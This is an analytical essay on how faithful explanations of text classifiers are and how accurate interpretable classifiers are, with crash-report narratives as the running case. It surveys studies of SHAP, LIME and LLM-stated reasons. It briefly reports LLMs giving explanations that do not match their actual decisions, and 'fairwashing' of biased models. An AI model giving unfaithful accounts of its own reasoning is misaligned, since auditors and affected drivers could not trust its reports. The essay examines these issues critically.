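Both tests run the classifier on text that no officer would write. Removing words can break the grammar, as with occlusion, and keeping only the top words leaves "earlier collision" surrounded by mask markers. BERT's original training included texts with some words masked, but not texts that were almost entirely masks. A fall in probability may therefore come from the missing evidence or from the strange text, and the tests do not separate these two causes.

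Some newer tests remove words at random instead of always removing the top few. They treat each word's score as the probability of keeping it, and remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so it can look better on sufficiency without ranking the words any better.

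Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words, π, on average:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. In this invented example, two methods rank four words identically, but method B's scores are the squares of method A's. With a target of π = 0.5, method A's scores need no change and method B's need α = 0.5.

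| Word | Method A | Method B | Method B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| earlier | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| stopped | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| traffic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Words kept on average | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Huang and Chan designed the test for decoder-only LLMs, which generate text one piece at a time based on the pieces before it. The test measures how much the alteration changes the probabilities of all possible next pieces, including "yes" and "no". The software repeats the measurement for many values of π. On tasks with Llama and Mistral models, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was best overall on sufficiency.

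The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the text is still unnatural because the software blanks out whole words. It sets the numbers that represent each of those words to zero, which doesn't normally happen in an LLM's input. Realistic replacements would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose them for each narrative.

### What the mathematics rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that some widely used attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model. The model must also come from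 a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A small example shows how this kind of failure can happen. The first classifier in the table is the one from the running example, and the second is made up for this example. A stands for "stopped traffic", B for "earlier" and C for "collision".

| Phrases present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
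| First classifier | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Second classifier | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both classifiers have Shapley values of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30 for the three phrases. Without "earlier", the first classifier's probability falls to 0.45 and the label changes, while the second's falls to 0.65 and the label stays the same. A driver who knew only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether her label depended on that word. The agency could find out by running the classifier once more with the word removed.

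The theorem shows what can go wrong in the worst case but not how often it does, and the accompanying experiments use tables and images instead of text. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the model's output, but this isn't evidence that LIME is more faithful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then answer that question better than a general-purpose score.

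Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer cannot behave like a sum of word scores, but their proof covers a simplified transformer that lacks the numbers encoding each word's position. A real model could in principle use those numbers to distinguish one "collision" from two. They argue that a network of realistic size could not learn to do this for every possible text. To check, they trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word weights. The models' output stayed almost constant however often a test text repeated the word "perfect".

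Additive scores can still put the words in a useful order. Leemann and colleagues also removed words from film reviews in order of their scores and measured how quickly the prediction dropped. SHAP tied for the best result, averaging 0.032 on a scale where lower is better. LIME averaged 0.094 and integrated gradients 0.502. LIME scored 0.024 on BERT but 0.230 on GPT-2, so an agency can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next.

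A deletion test also gives SHAP and LIME an advantage, since both calculate their scores by deleting words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) likewise found that SHAP performed strongly on text classification, but gradient-based methods were close behind. Methods that used only attention weights did notably worse.

### When methods disagree

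An agency that explains the same label with two methods will often get two different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to a classifier that sorted news sentences by topic. It compared the eleven words that each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank on both lists.

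That is a strict measure. If one method ranks "collision" first, "earlier" second and "stopped" third, and another swaps the first two, only a third of the positions match, although the lists contain the same words. But agreement was also limited when order didn't count, and even two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network than a transformer, so the exact figures may not carry over to a modern encoder.

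*PLEX* (2025) proposes a way to explain LLM-based classifiers without altering the text, and compares its results with LIME's on an emotion-detection task. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but only about half of their top three words matched. The overlap rose again for longer lists, which *PLEX* interprets as a sign that the methods converge. Part of the rise is automatic, because two lists of words from the same sentence must overlap completely once they include every word.

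Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Occlusion and Shapley values give different numbers for the running example because they measure different things. But practitioners then need a reason to choose one method over the other, and they often lack one. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often met such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved them with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

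Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, because it may simply reflect how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more, and the developer can set how much they agree.

The owner of a biased model can also make its explanations look fair. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this "fairwashing". Both methods test a model on altered texts, and its outputs on those texts may not show how it treats real records. An auditor who suspects fairwashing shouldn't rely on the owner's explanations. She could instead run the saved model on realistic records that differ only in the disputed detail, such as a person's name.

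### A test inside the model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) changed a model's internal features instead of its input. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, software that splits a model's internal numbers into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea, such as praise.

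Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was a logistic regression and the other a small neural network. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' output. To test each feature's effect in GPT-2 itself, they strengthened it inside the model and measured how far this shifted the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

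Across the 116 features tested, SHAP's scores correlated only weakly with the size of this effect, at 0.26 for the logistic regression and 0.28 for the neural network, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the direction of the effect, meaning whether a feature pushed the model towards praise or criticism, were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was clearly different from zero. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Three methods can therefore broadly agree even when all of them poorly reflect what happens inside the model.

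The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it first appears. For the logistic regression, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean value in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean value in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of similar reviews, so the difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, and they did better on direction among the features active in a sentence, but the correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09.

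SHAP also explained the probes, whereas the experiment measured GPT-2. SHAP's scores are exact for the logistic regression, so the weak correlations can't come from errors in explaining that probe. They show that a correct explanation of one model may be of little use for understanding another, even when the first takes its input from the second.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a clause expressing an opinion to 100 sentences and deleted the only opinion word from another 100. SHAP scored a feature changed by the edit above an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, when guessing would give 50%. Word scores for crash narratives might have a similar weakness. If the correct label is "no" because the officer never wrote why the traffic had stopped, no word in the narrative can be highlighted as the reason.

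### Tests of stated reasons

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' own accounts of their predictions with their SHAP values. Four small LLMs predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences from financial tables. The researchers asked each LLM whether a given feature, such as a company's profits, would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction. They then checked whether the feature's SHAP values across 250 records rose as the feature increased, fell or did neither.

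The LLMs' answers matched the SHAP values for 25% to 50% of features, depending on the model. Guessing among the three options would match 33%. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, the answers matched for 29% to 57% of features. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the LLMs judged features by their names. For example, "profit" sounds favourable regardless of how the model uses the number.

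These figures don't show how faithful an explanation of a single label would be, because AlMarri and colleagues asked about each feature in general. The SHAP values were also rough estimates. The LLMs were poor classifiers, two of them worse than chance on the licence data, so they may have had no stable rule to describe.

A stated counterfactual is easier to check, because the software can make the suggested change and run the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs this way. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts, then generated changes to those facts that were meant to reverse the prediction. The datasets contained every possible combination of the facts, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would have worked.

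When prompted only for a counterfactual, the models suggested changes that nearly always reversed the prediction, but the change was the smallest possible one in only 3% of cases. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That answer is true but uninformative, because it doesn't show how large the house needed to be. When prompted for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the prediction. On the income data, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

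An agency that asks an LLM what would have changed a crash label therefore has to run the edited narrative through the classifier before sharing the answer. It could also use software to search for a small edit that changes the label, as Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. An LLM first answered a question about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

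gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models tested on 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. An LLM's explanation therefore seems to contain information about that LLM's behaviour that an outsider can't infer from the answer alone.

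But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. A crash classifier could similarly cite the official definition of a secondary crash but give a different label when only the road's name changed.

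A helpful explanation may summarize the model's general behavior well without describing how it reached this particular answer. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how a classifier will treat similar records, but it is less satisfactory for a driver who wants to know what determined her own label. The cases were also short descriptions built from tables, so the gains could differ for police narratives.

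*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit the reasons an LLM states, partly because the LLM can give different answers and reasons for the same input. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer for each case, so some explanations may have looked misleading because the model's answers vary at random. An agency could reduce this problem by running each narrative several times and testing whether the cited words affect how often the model answers "yes".

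Having an LLM reason for longer may not help much, since Mayne and colleagues found only limited gains from increasing the models' reasoning strength.

### Matching the wrong model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RaX-Crash*, report a result that an agency could easily mistake for evidence of faithfulness. They trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, on coded New York City data to predict whether a crash caused no injury, an injury or a death. Two small language models, LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, predicted severity from a short text summary of each crash and generated an explanation for each prediction.

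Zhu and colleagues then compared the risk factors in these explanations with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for the same crash. LLaMA's explanations mentioned 67% of those features, and 57% of the factors they mentioned were among the three. The study's alignment score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.61 for LLaMA and 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1.

The SHAP values describe XGBoost, not the language models. XGBoost predicted 78% of severities correctly, LLaMA 59% and DeepSeek-R1 50%. LLaMA's predictions must therefore have differed from XGBoost's for at least 19% of the crashes, and DeepSeek-R1's for at least 28%. In those cases, an explanation that matched the SHAP values would give XGBoost's reasons for a prediction that XGBoost didn't make. Even where the predictions were the same, the models could have reached them in different ways.

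Zhu and colleagues propose using the language models mainly to explain XGBoost's predictions to the public, so XGBoost is the right model to compare the explanations with. But in their design the language model receives XGBoost's probabilities, not its SHAP values, so its explanation of why XGBoost made a prediction is a guess. The guess can often be good, because the summary lists details such as the time of day and seat belt use, which are widely known to affect injuries.

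A simple check would compare each explanation with the SHAP values of a different, randomly chosen crash. If the score stayed near 0.61, the explanations would be listing common risk factors rather than the ones that mattered for each prediction. A better design would give the language model the SHAP values and have software check that its explanation included them. The text would then be as faithful as the SHAP values.

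### Using an explanation as a lead

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this evidence and still use explanations to look for gross errors, because an explanation doesn't have to be right every time if somebody tests what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, confirmed their suspicion about the word "Posting" by counting the training examples that contained it.

An agency could do the same if LIME gave "interstate" a high score in several crash narratives. It could replace the word with "road" in 500 flagged narratives and run the encoder again, which would take about two seconds at the Kentucky encoder's speed. If 60 of the labels changed, the fault would be real, even if LIME's scores were inaccurate in other respects. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking direct questions of this kind. Disagreement between methods is useful here because each method may suggest different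 words to test.

An explanation that wrongly suggests a fault wastes only a little time, but a fault that the explanations miss stays in the classifier. Explanations that reveal no shortcuts are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has none, especially if its owner produced them. Agencies can also find faults by reading the classifier's errors, as Rafe and Das did with police pursuits. Explanations add most when the test records share a misleading pattern with the training records, because relying on that pattern then produces no errors to read.

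This defence is weaker for a driver who receives a single explanation and cannot test it. Before sending the explanation, the agency can test it by replacing the cited words with a few plausible alternatives. If the label never changes, the agency should withhold the explanation and have a person review the record.

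## Do interpretable classifiers lose accuracy on safety records?

Explanations of opaque classifiers are wrong often enough to make Rudin's alternative, using an interpretable classifier instead, attractive if it makes about as few mistakes as an opaque one. On crash records, whether it does depends heavily on the task. An interpretable model was far worse than opaque ones at finding secondary crashes in Kentucky, but in Arkansas a set of keyword rules did about as well as the best LLMs at filling in coded fields.

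### Secondary crashes in Kentucky

Four trained analysts read 16,656 Kentucky narratives from 2015 to 2022 and confirmed 3,803 secondary crashes. Zhang and Chen trained five encoders and a logistic regression on the narratives from before 2022 and tested them on the 1,771 from 2022, which included 437 secondary crashes. They also tested several LLMs on the same 2022 narratives, with written instructions and no training. The table shows some of the results.

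| Model | Secondary crashes missed | False flags | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned encoder) | 47 | 38 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 62 | 62 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 26 | 170 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 111 | 149 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 145 | 156 | 0.66 |

RoBERTa made 85 mistakes and the logistic regression made 301. RoBERTa missed about one secondary crash in nine, and the logistic regression missed one in three. An agency could lower the logistic regression's threshold to miss fewer crashes, but the model would then raise more false flags. It already raised nearly as many as Gemma, which missed only 26 crashes.

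Opaque models were not always much more accurate. The smallest Llama model, whose decision rule nobody can read, made 260 mistakes, not many fewer than the logistic regression.

The gap matters less if the agency only wants a statewide total. The logistic regression flagged 448 crashes and RoBERTa flagged 428, when the true number was 437. The logistic regression's missed crashes and false flags almost cancelled out, so its total was about as good as RoBERTa's. An accurate total would not help a driver whose record carried one of the 156 false flags. It might not help a road agency either. If the model flagged too many crashes on interstates and missed crashes on city streets, the state total could be right while the totals for individual roads were wrong.

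Zhang and Chen also tested only one readable model, based on single-word counts. They did not try a scoring system, a rule list or a model that answers named questions, so their result doesn't show how well the best readable classifier would do. The same kind of word-count model had reached an F1 score of 0.75 on earlier Kentucky data, so the size of the gap partly depends on the test.

### What the filters do to the result

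The 1,771 test narratives are not typical crash records, because the researchers filtered the records before anyone read them. They first looked for pairs of crashes close together in place and time. The second crash had to occur within 2 miles and 100 minutes of the first on motorways and similar roads, and within half a mile and 40 minutes on other roads. The researchers then applied the keyword filter described earlier.

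Together, these filters removed roughly 99% of the year's about 150,000 crashes. Most of the discarded records were presumably easy to classify, such as a car hitting a deer on an empty road. The test therefore concentrates on difficult cases, and the accuracy gap between the two models would probably be smaller across the whole database.

The number of false flags could still be large. If the logistic regression wrongly flagged just 1% of the roughly 148,000 discarded records, it would add about 1,480 false flags, more than three times the number of true secondary crashes in the test. The study did not run either model on those records, so their actual false-flag rates there are unknown.

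The count of 47 crashes that RoBERTa missed also leaves out those in records that the filters removed. If the first crash happened three miles away, for example, the narrative never reached the analysts.

The filters are readable rules, and they save more work than the classifier does. At three minutes each, people could read the 1,771 remaining narratives in about 89 hours, and probably less, since the three-minute estimate comes from reviewers who were checking 20 coded fields at once. An agency that needed a defensible label for every secondary crash could therefore use the filters and have people read everything that passed. An opaque classifier would be more useful for searching the records that the filters discard, but its accuracy there is unknown.

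### Coded fields in Arkansas

Bharati and colleagues had six LLMs fill in six fields for each of 4,194 fatal crashes from the narrative alone, then compared the answers with the official codes. As a baseline, they wrote keyword rules that they call deliberately crude. For example, the rules coded a crash as in a work zone if the narrative mentioned a work zone or construction, and otherwise answered "no".

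The rules matched the official code for an average of 57% of values across the six fields, compared with 38.5% for GPT-5.5 High, the best LLM. Always choosing the most common code matched 76.5%. Because guessing common codes can raise raw agreement, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa and macro F1, which averages F1 scores across codes so that rare codes count as much as common ones. The rules scored 0.264 on kappa and 0.226 on macro F1, compared with 0.275 and 0.211 for GPT-5.5 High. According to the paper's text, the rules beat five of the six LLMs on macro F1, but in its table they beat all six.

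The averages conceal enormous differences between fields. This table gives the share of crashes for which each answer matched the official code.

| Coded field | Best LLM | Worst LLM | Always the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 0.975 | 0.582 | 0.871 |
| Manner of crash, such as head-on | 0.788 | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Type of intersection | 0.443 | 0.005 | 0.802 |
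| Work zone | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.979 |
| Road surface condition | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.839 |
| Light condition | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.553 |

The LLMs did well on the two fields that officers usually describe in a narrative. They scored almost zero on light and road surface because they nearly always answered "unknown", which counted as a mismatch whenever the database had a specific code. The prompt told them to answer "unknown" when the narrative gave no clear evidence. When the LLMs did give a specific answer, it matched the official code 88% to 95% of the time.

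The keyword rules had an advantage here because, when they matched no keyword, they defaulted to the most common code in four of the fields. For light and road surface, they returned "unknown" instead. The rules gave a specific answer for 67.2% of all values, so they must have matched a keyword for light or surface in only about 1.6% of cases. The narratives, which average 35 words, evidently almost never mention either, so an LLM that answers "unknown" for these fields is probably reading the text correctly.

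An agency could give the LLMs the same defaults with a line of code. For example, replacing "unknown" with "no" in the work-zone field would probably raise their agreement from below 10% to well above 90%, without making them better at reading. The study doesn't report the rules' results for each field. But if the rules did about as well on intersections and work zones as always giving the same answer, they would average roughly 0.81 on the first two fields in the table, where GPT-5.5 High averaged 0.88. On that estimate, the LLM still did better on the fields that narratives actually describe.

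### Why official codes are a doubtful yardstick

Human coders in Arkansas fill in the database from the full crash report, and nobody independently checked their codes for this study. A mismatch could mean that the LLM misread the narrative, the coder made a mistake, or the code came from a part of the report the LLM wasn't given. The database had a specific code for all but 50 of 25,164 values, so "unknown" could almost never be scored as correct.

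Some mismatches may come from pairing a narrative with the codes for a different crash, because the two had no shared identifier and the researchers linked them by date, time and road name. About a quarter of the narratives had no match. Restricting the comparison to pairs whose recorded times matched exactly changed each model's agreement by less than 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that loosely matched times were not a major problem.

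In Texas, too, a classifier that scored poorly against officers' codes did much better against human readers' labels. The Kentucky results better show how well classifiers read the narratives, because analysts had determined the correct answers from those narratives. If Zhang and Chen had used the officers' "secondary" codes instead, about nine in ten "yes" labels would have been wrong.

The Arkansas study also didn't test the LLMs under ideal conditions. The researchers uploaded a whole year's narratives at once, about 500 on average, and ran each model only once. They did not test a fine-tuned encoder. Their results are a good reason to compare any LLM with a simple rule before buying it, but they do not show that keyword rules classify narratives as well as LLMs do. Bharati and colleagues recommend having people label 400 to 600 crashes to settle the question.

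### Medical devices in China

The medical-device study by Han and colleagues appears to offer better evidence that interpretable models lose little accuracy. On its 42,000 entries from a Chinese registry, logistic regression was right 82% of the time, XGBoost 86% and a convolutional neural network 88%.

However, this logistic regression apparently ran on numerical features from BERT that have no names, instead of on word counts, so its score does not measure the accuracy of a classifier that people can read.

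The neural network's reported accuracy of 88% is also doubtful. Overall accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, weighted by class size, so it can't be higher than the highest recall. The network's recall was 39% for low-risk devices, 75% for medium-risk and 83% for high-risk. If these figures come from the same test as the 88%, the network's accuracy was at most 83%, about the same as the logistic regression's.

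Two LLMs classified only about 46% of entries correctly, but this does not show that LLMs in general are bad at the task. These two were small, with seven and eight billion parameters. They were not trained for the task and were given only the class names "low", "medium" and "high" risk, without definitions. Han and colleagues tested them on 1,000 entries because running them was expensive, although another passage in the paper describes a sample of ten. Han and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly with those of the trained models.

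### Single words, word order and cause

Interpretable classifiers lose little accuracy when a few distinctive words determine the label. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) compared word-count models with a fine-tuned nine-billion-parameter model on short descriptions of symptoms. The best word-count models were right 98.75% of the time and beat the large model. In one description of psoriasis, removing the clause about silvery scales, which a keyword rule could also have used, lowered the large model's probability for the right disease from over 99.99% to 0.12%.

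*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier for harmful content and calls its task "largely lexical". On that task, a fine-tuned encoder beat logistic regression by only about four points. *SeaAlert* (2026) reports a similarly small gap in rating the severity of artificially generated maritime distress messages.

| Task | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in Polish | 0.868 | 0.911 |
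| Harmful content, new source of text | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| Severity of distress messages | about 0.70 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Secondary crashes in Kentucky | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The scores are F1 for Kentucky and macro F1 for the other tasks, so only the gaps within each row are comparable. Kentucky's gap of 0.24 is more than five times as large as any other.

A secondary crash is hard to recognise from single words because the label depends on what caused the crash. The filters had already removed narratives without crash-related words, so the models had to distinguish "traffic stopped for an earlier collision" from an account of two impacts in one collision. Adding word pairs had not helped in earlier Kentucky work. Wrong-way driving is also hard to recognise from single words. A narrative might describe a vehicle "traveling northbound in southbound lanes", where each word is common in ordinary crash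 reports and only the combination shows that the driver was going the wrong way. Zhang and Chen cite a study in which BERT beat conventional classifiers on this task.

Misspellings can also widen the accuracy gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which replaced logistic regression with neural networks for coding injuries, gives the example of "lansaper" for "landscaper". A word-count model treats the two as unrelated. The logistic regression in *Baszta* also counted fragments of three to five letters, so it could link the two spellings through "lan", "ape" and "per". Counting fragments makes a model more tolerant of errors but harder to read, because an auditor can't easily judge what a weight on "ape" means.

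An agency could therefore choose a different classifier for each field. It might use a keyword rule to find crashes involving deer and an encoder to find secondary crashes. It would then need to explain an opaque model only for secondary crashes.

### How many labelled records there are

The Kentucky RoBERTa model was trained on 14,885 narratives, including 3,366 true secondary crashes. Few agencies have that many reviewed examples of a rare event. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* (Parker, 2025) used DistilBERT, a small encoder, to classify US homicide records. DistilBERT needed at least 1,500 labelled records to reach an F1 score of 0.6. Adding positive examples to the training data did not substantially improve the score.

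An LLM can be a better choice than a fine-tuned encoder when training examples are scarce. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) compares RoBERTa with GPT-5.2 on police and coroner narratives about suicides. Both models are opaque, so the study does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but it shows how much an encoder's accuracy depends on its training data. The models looked for 25 circumstances, such as eviction or the burden of caring for a relative. Of the circumstances with fewer than 5,000 positive training examples, 14 allowed a comparison, and GPT-5.2 did better on all of them. For abuse or neglect, which had 182 examples, RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.13 and GPT-5.2's was 0.89. RoBERTa did better on four of the ten circumstances with more than 5,000 examples.

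These scores would be lower in ordinary use because half of the test narratives for each circumstance were positive. Caregiver burden appeared in only 322 of the 191,696 training narratives. A model that found all 322 but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 9,600 false flags.

Readable models are not necessarily more accurate when labels are scarce, either. In Kentucky, the largest Llama model, given no training examples, made fewer than half as many mistakes as the logistic regression trained on almost 15,000. Keyword rules need no training examples, but they work only if people can anticipate the wording. Martin and colleagues excluded circumstances that keywords could identify, such as mental-health problems signalled by the word "schizophrenia", so their test did not measure how well a readable rule would do on those.

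More data also won't always close the gap. In the *SeaAlert* experiment, both logistic regression and RoBERTa improved little after about half the training data, and RoBERTa stayed slightly ahead.

### How noisy the labels are

Theory suggests that simple models do well when labels contain many errors. A complex model can learn chance patterns in its training data and then do worse on new records, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise also makes many different models perform about equally well, so it is more likely that one of them is readable.

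This argument holds only if the simpler models can represent the underlying pattern well enough, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states. Single-word counts can't represent which crash caused which, so noise gives an agency little reason to expect a word-count model to match an encoder on secondary crashes. The agency might still find a good readable model of another kind.

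Noise can also make a real gap look smaller. RoBERTa was right about 95.2% of the Kentucky test narratives and the logistic regression about 83.0%, a difference of 12.2 percentage points. Suppose someone had randomly reversed a share e of the correct labels. Each model's measured accuracy would become

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

With e at 20%, RoBERTa would appear to be right 77.1% of the time and the logistic regression 69.8%. The difference would shrink to 7.3 points even though neither model had changed. An agency that tested both on unreliable codes might wrongly conclude that it would lose little accuracy by choosing the readable model.

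Real coding errors are rarely random, and systematic errors can favour the opaque model. An encoder that learned officers' habit of marking second impacts as secondary crashes would match the codes more often while its labels became less accurate. Zhang and Chen cite an Iowa study in which LLMs' reasoning aligned well with human experts even though fine-tuned encoders scored higher on accuracy. Before measuring how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, an agency should have people label a test set by reading the narratives.

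### Could named questions close the gap?

The concept-based models described earlier might be more accurate than models based on word counts, because they use a language model to read the narrative before applying a readable rule. No published study appears to have compared such a model with an opaque one on crash, injury or near-miss narratives, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of text.

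Sauter, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability for Churn Classification*, tested an interpretable classifier on calls to a European telecommunications company. GPT-4 scored each call on seven concepts, such as whether the customer mentioned moving house, and quoted the relevant words. A logistic regression then predicted from these scores whether the customer intended to cancel. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the company's encoder and 0.95 for GPT-4 answering directly. The test covered 200 calls, only 28 of them from customers who wanted to cancel, so one or two calls could reverse the order of the logistic regression and the encoder. The encoder also read only the beginning of long calls.

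The choice of concepts mattered far more than these differences. When an LLM proposed the concepts without help, accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.72, lower than the 0.86 that always answering "no" would have achieved on the test calls. The company's experts had to remove overlapping concepts and clarify others. An agency has an advantage because official definitions already supply many of the questions. For example, the coding manual that Martin and colleagues used allows the code "household substance abuse" only if the victim was a child, someone else used the substance, and that person lived in the same home. GPT-5.2's F1 score on this circumstance was 0.31 with only the name and 0.81 with the full rules.

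A classifier that relies on named questions can also miss evidence that an opaque model would use. Sauter and colleagues found that their model missed customers who cancelled without giving a reason, because none of the concepts applied. Similarly, a crash model whose questions were all about queues and debris might miss a narrative that said only "secondary to the crash in report 1042".

If the software learns its own concepts, nobody has to choose questions in advance, but the model is harder to interpret. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) trained such a model and used an LLM to help name the concepts afterwards. It did nearly as well as an opaque encoder at detecting toxic comments but worse at recognising emotions, especially rare ones. Safety records may pose the same problem, because most of their categories are rare. A second version, which started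 from an encoder already trained on the task, lost much less accuracy.

Results on images are also mixed. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a concept-based model that matched its opaque counterpart on most datasets, but a researcher who developed a different concept-based model told MIT News that black-box models "still outperform ours".

Kentucky's reviewed narratives would allow a direct test on crash records. At the largest Llama model's speed, it would take about eight hours to ask three questions about each of the 1,771 test narratives and about 200 older ones used to fit the final rule. Comparing the results with Zhang and Chen's for RoBERTa and logistic regression on the same narratives would then show how much of the accuracy gap the questions closed.

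## Do explanations help people find and correct errors?

An explanation reduces errors only if somebody uses it to notice and correct a wrong label. In crash research, word scores have helped analysts work out why a classifier made a mistake, but usually after a person had already found it. In most controlled experiments, explanations did not make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, although participants said the explanations were helpful. None of the experiments described here used crash or injury records.

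### Intersection crashes in Iowa

Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, tested nine classifiers that used Iowa police narratives to label crashes as intersection-related or not. Five used small language models, including several versions of BERT, and four were LLMs. Four specialists, each with at least five years' experience in crash analysis, then independently labelled 50 of the narratives.

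The table shows four of the classifiers. The last two columns give the share of total SHAP weight on words for places, such as "intersection" and "signal", and on words for context and timing, such as "approaching" and "before".

| Classifier | Match with coded fields | Match with experts | Place words | Context words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT sentence embeddings | 83% | 82% | 42.6% | 14.2% |
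| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81% | 90% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| BERT without crash training | 58% | 90% | 21.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus (LLM) | 79% | 94% | – | – |

The model that best matched the coded fields relied most on place words and agreed least with the experts. In one narrative, a car was slowing to turn right when another car struck it from behind, "pushing it into the intersection". The model gave this crash a 0.93 probability of being intersection-related, with 37.2% of the SHAP weight on the word "intersection" and only 5.4% on "pushing it into". All four experts disagreed with the label because the impact happened before the intersection.

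The scores suggest that the model reacts to the mention of an intersection without working out where the cars collided. But the experts found the error, and SHAP only helped explain it. An analyst who had seen the label and the scores without reading the narrative would probably have accepted both, because the word "intersection" seems like a good reason to call a crash intersection-related.

Bhagat and colleagues do not report testing the diagnosis by changing the wording. In another of their examples, a driver lost control on a curve about a quarter of a mile from an intersection, and the same model labelled the crash intersection-related. An analyst could easily run such a test by varying the distance from ten feet to a mile in a few hundred similar narratives and checking whether the label changes.

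The comparison with experts rests on a very small sample, so the gap between 82% and 90% amounts to about four narratives. The study also gives conflicting figures for how well the experts agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two coders, is 0.52 in one passage and 0.20 in another. The kappa for pairs of experts is 0.25 in one passage and 0.58 in another.

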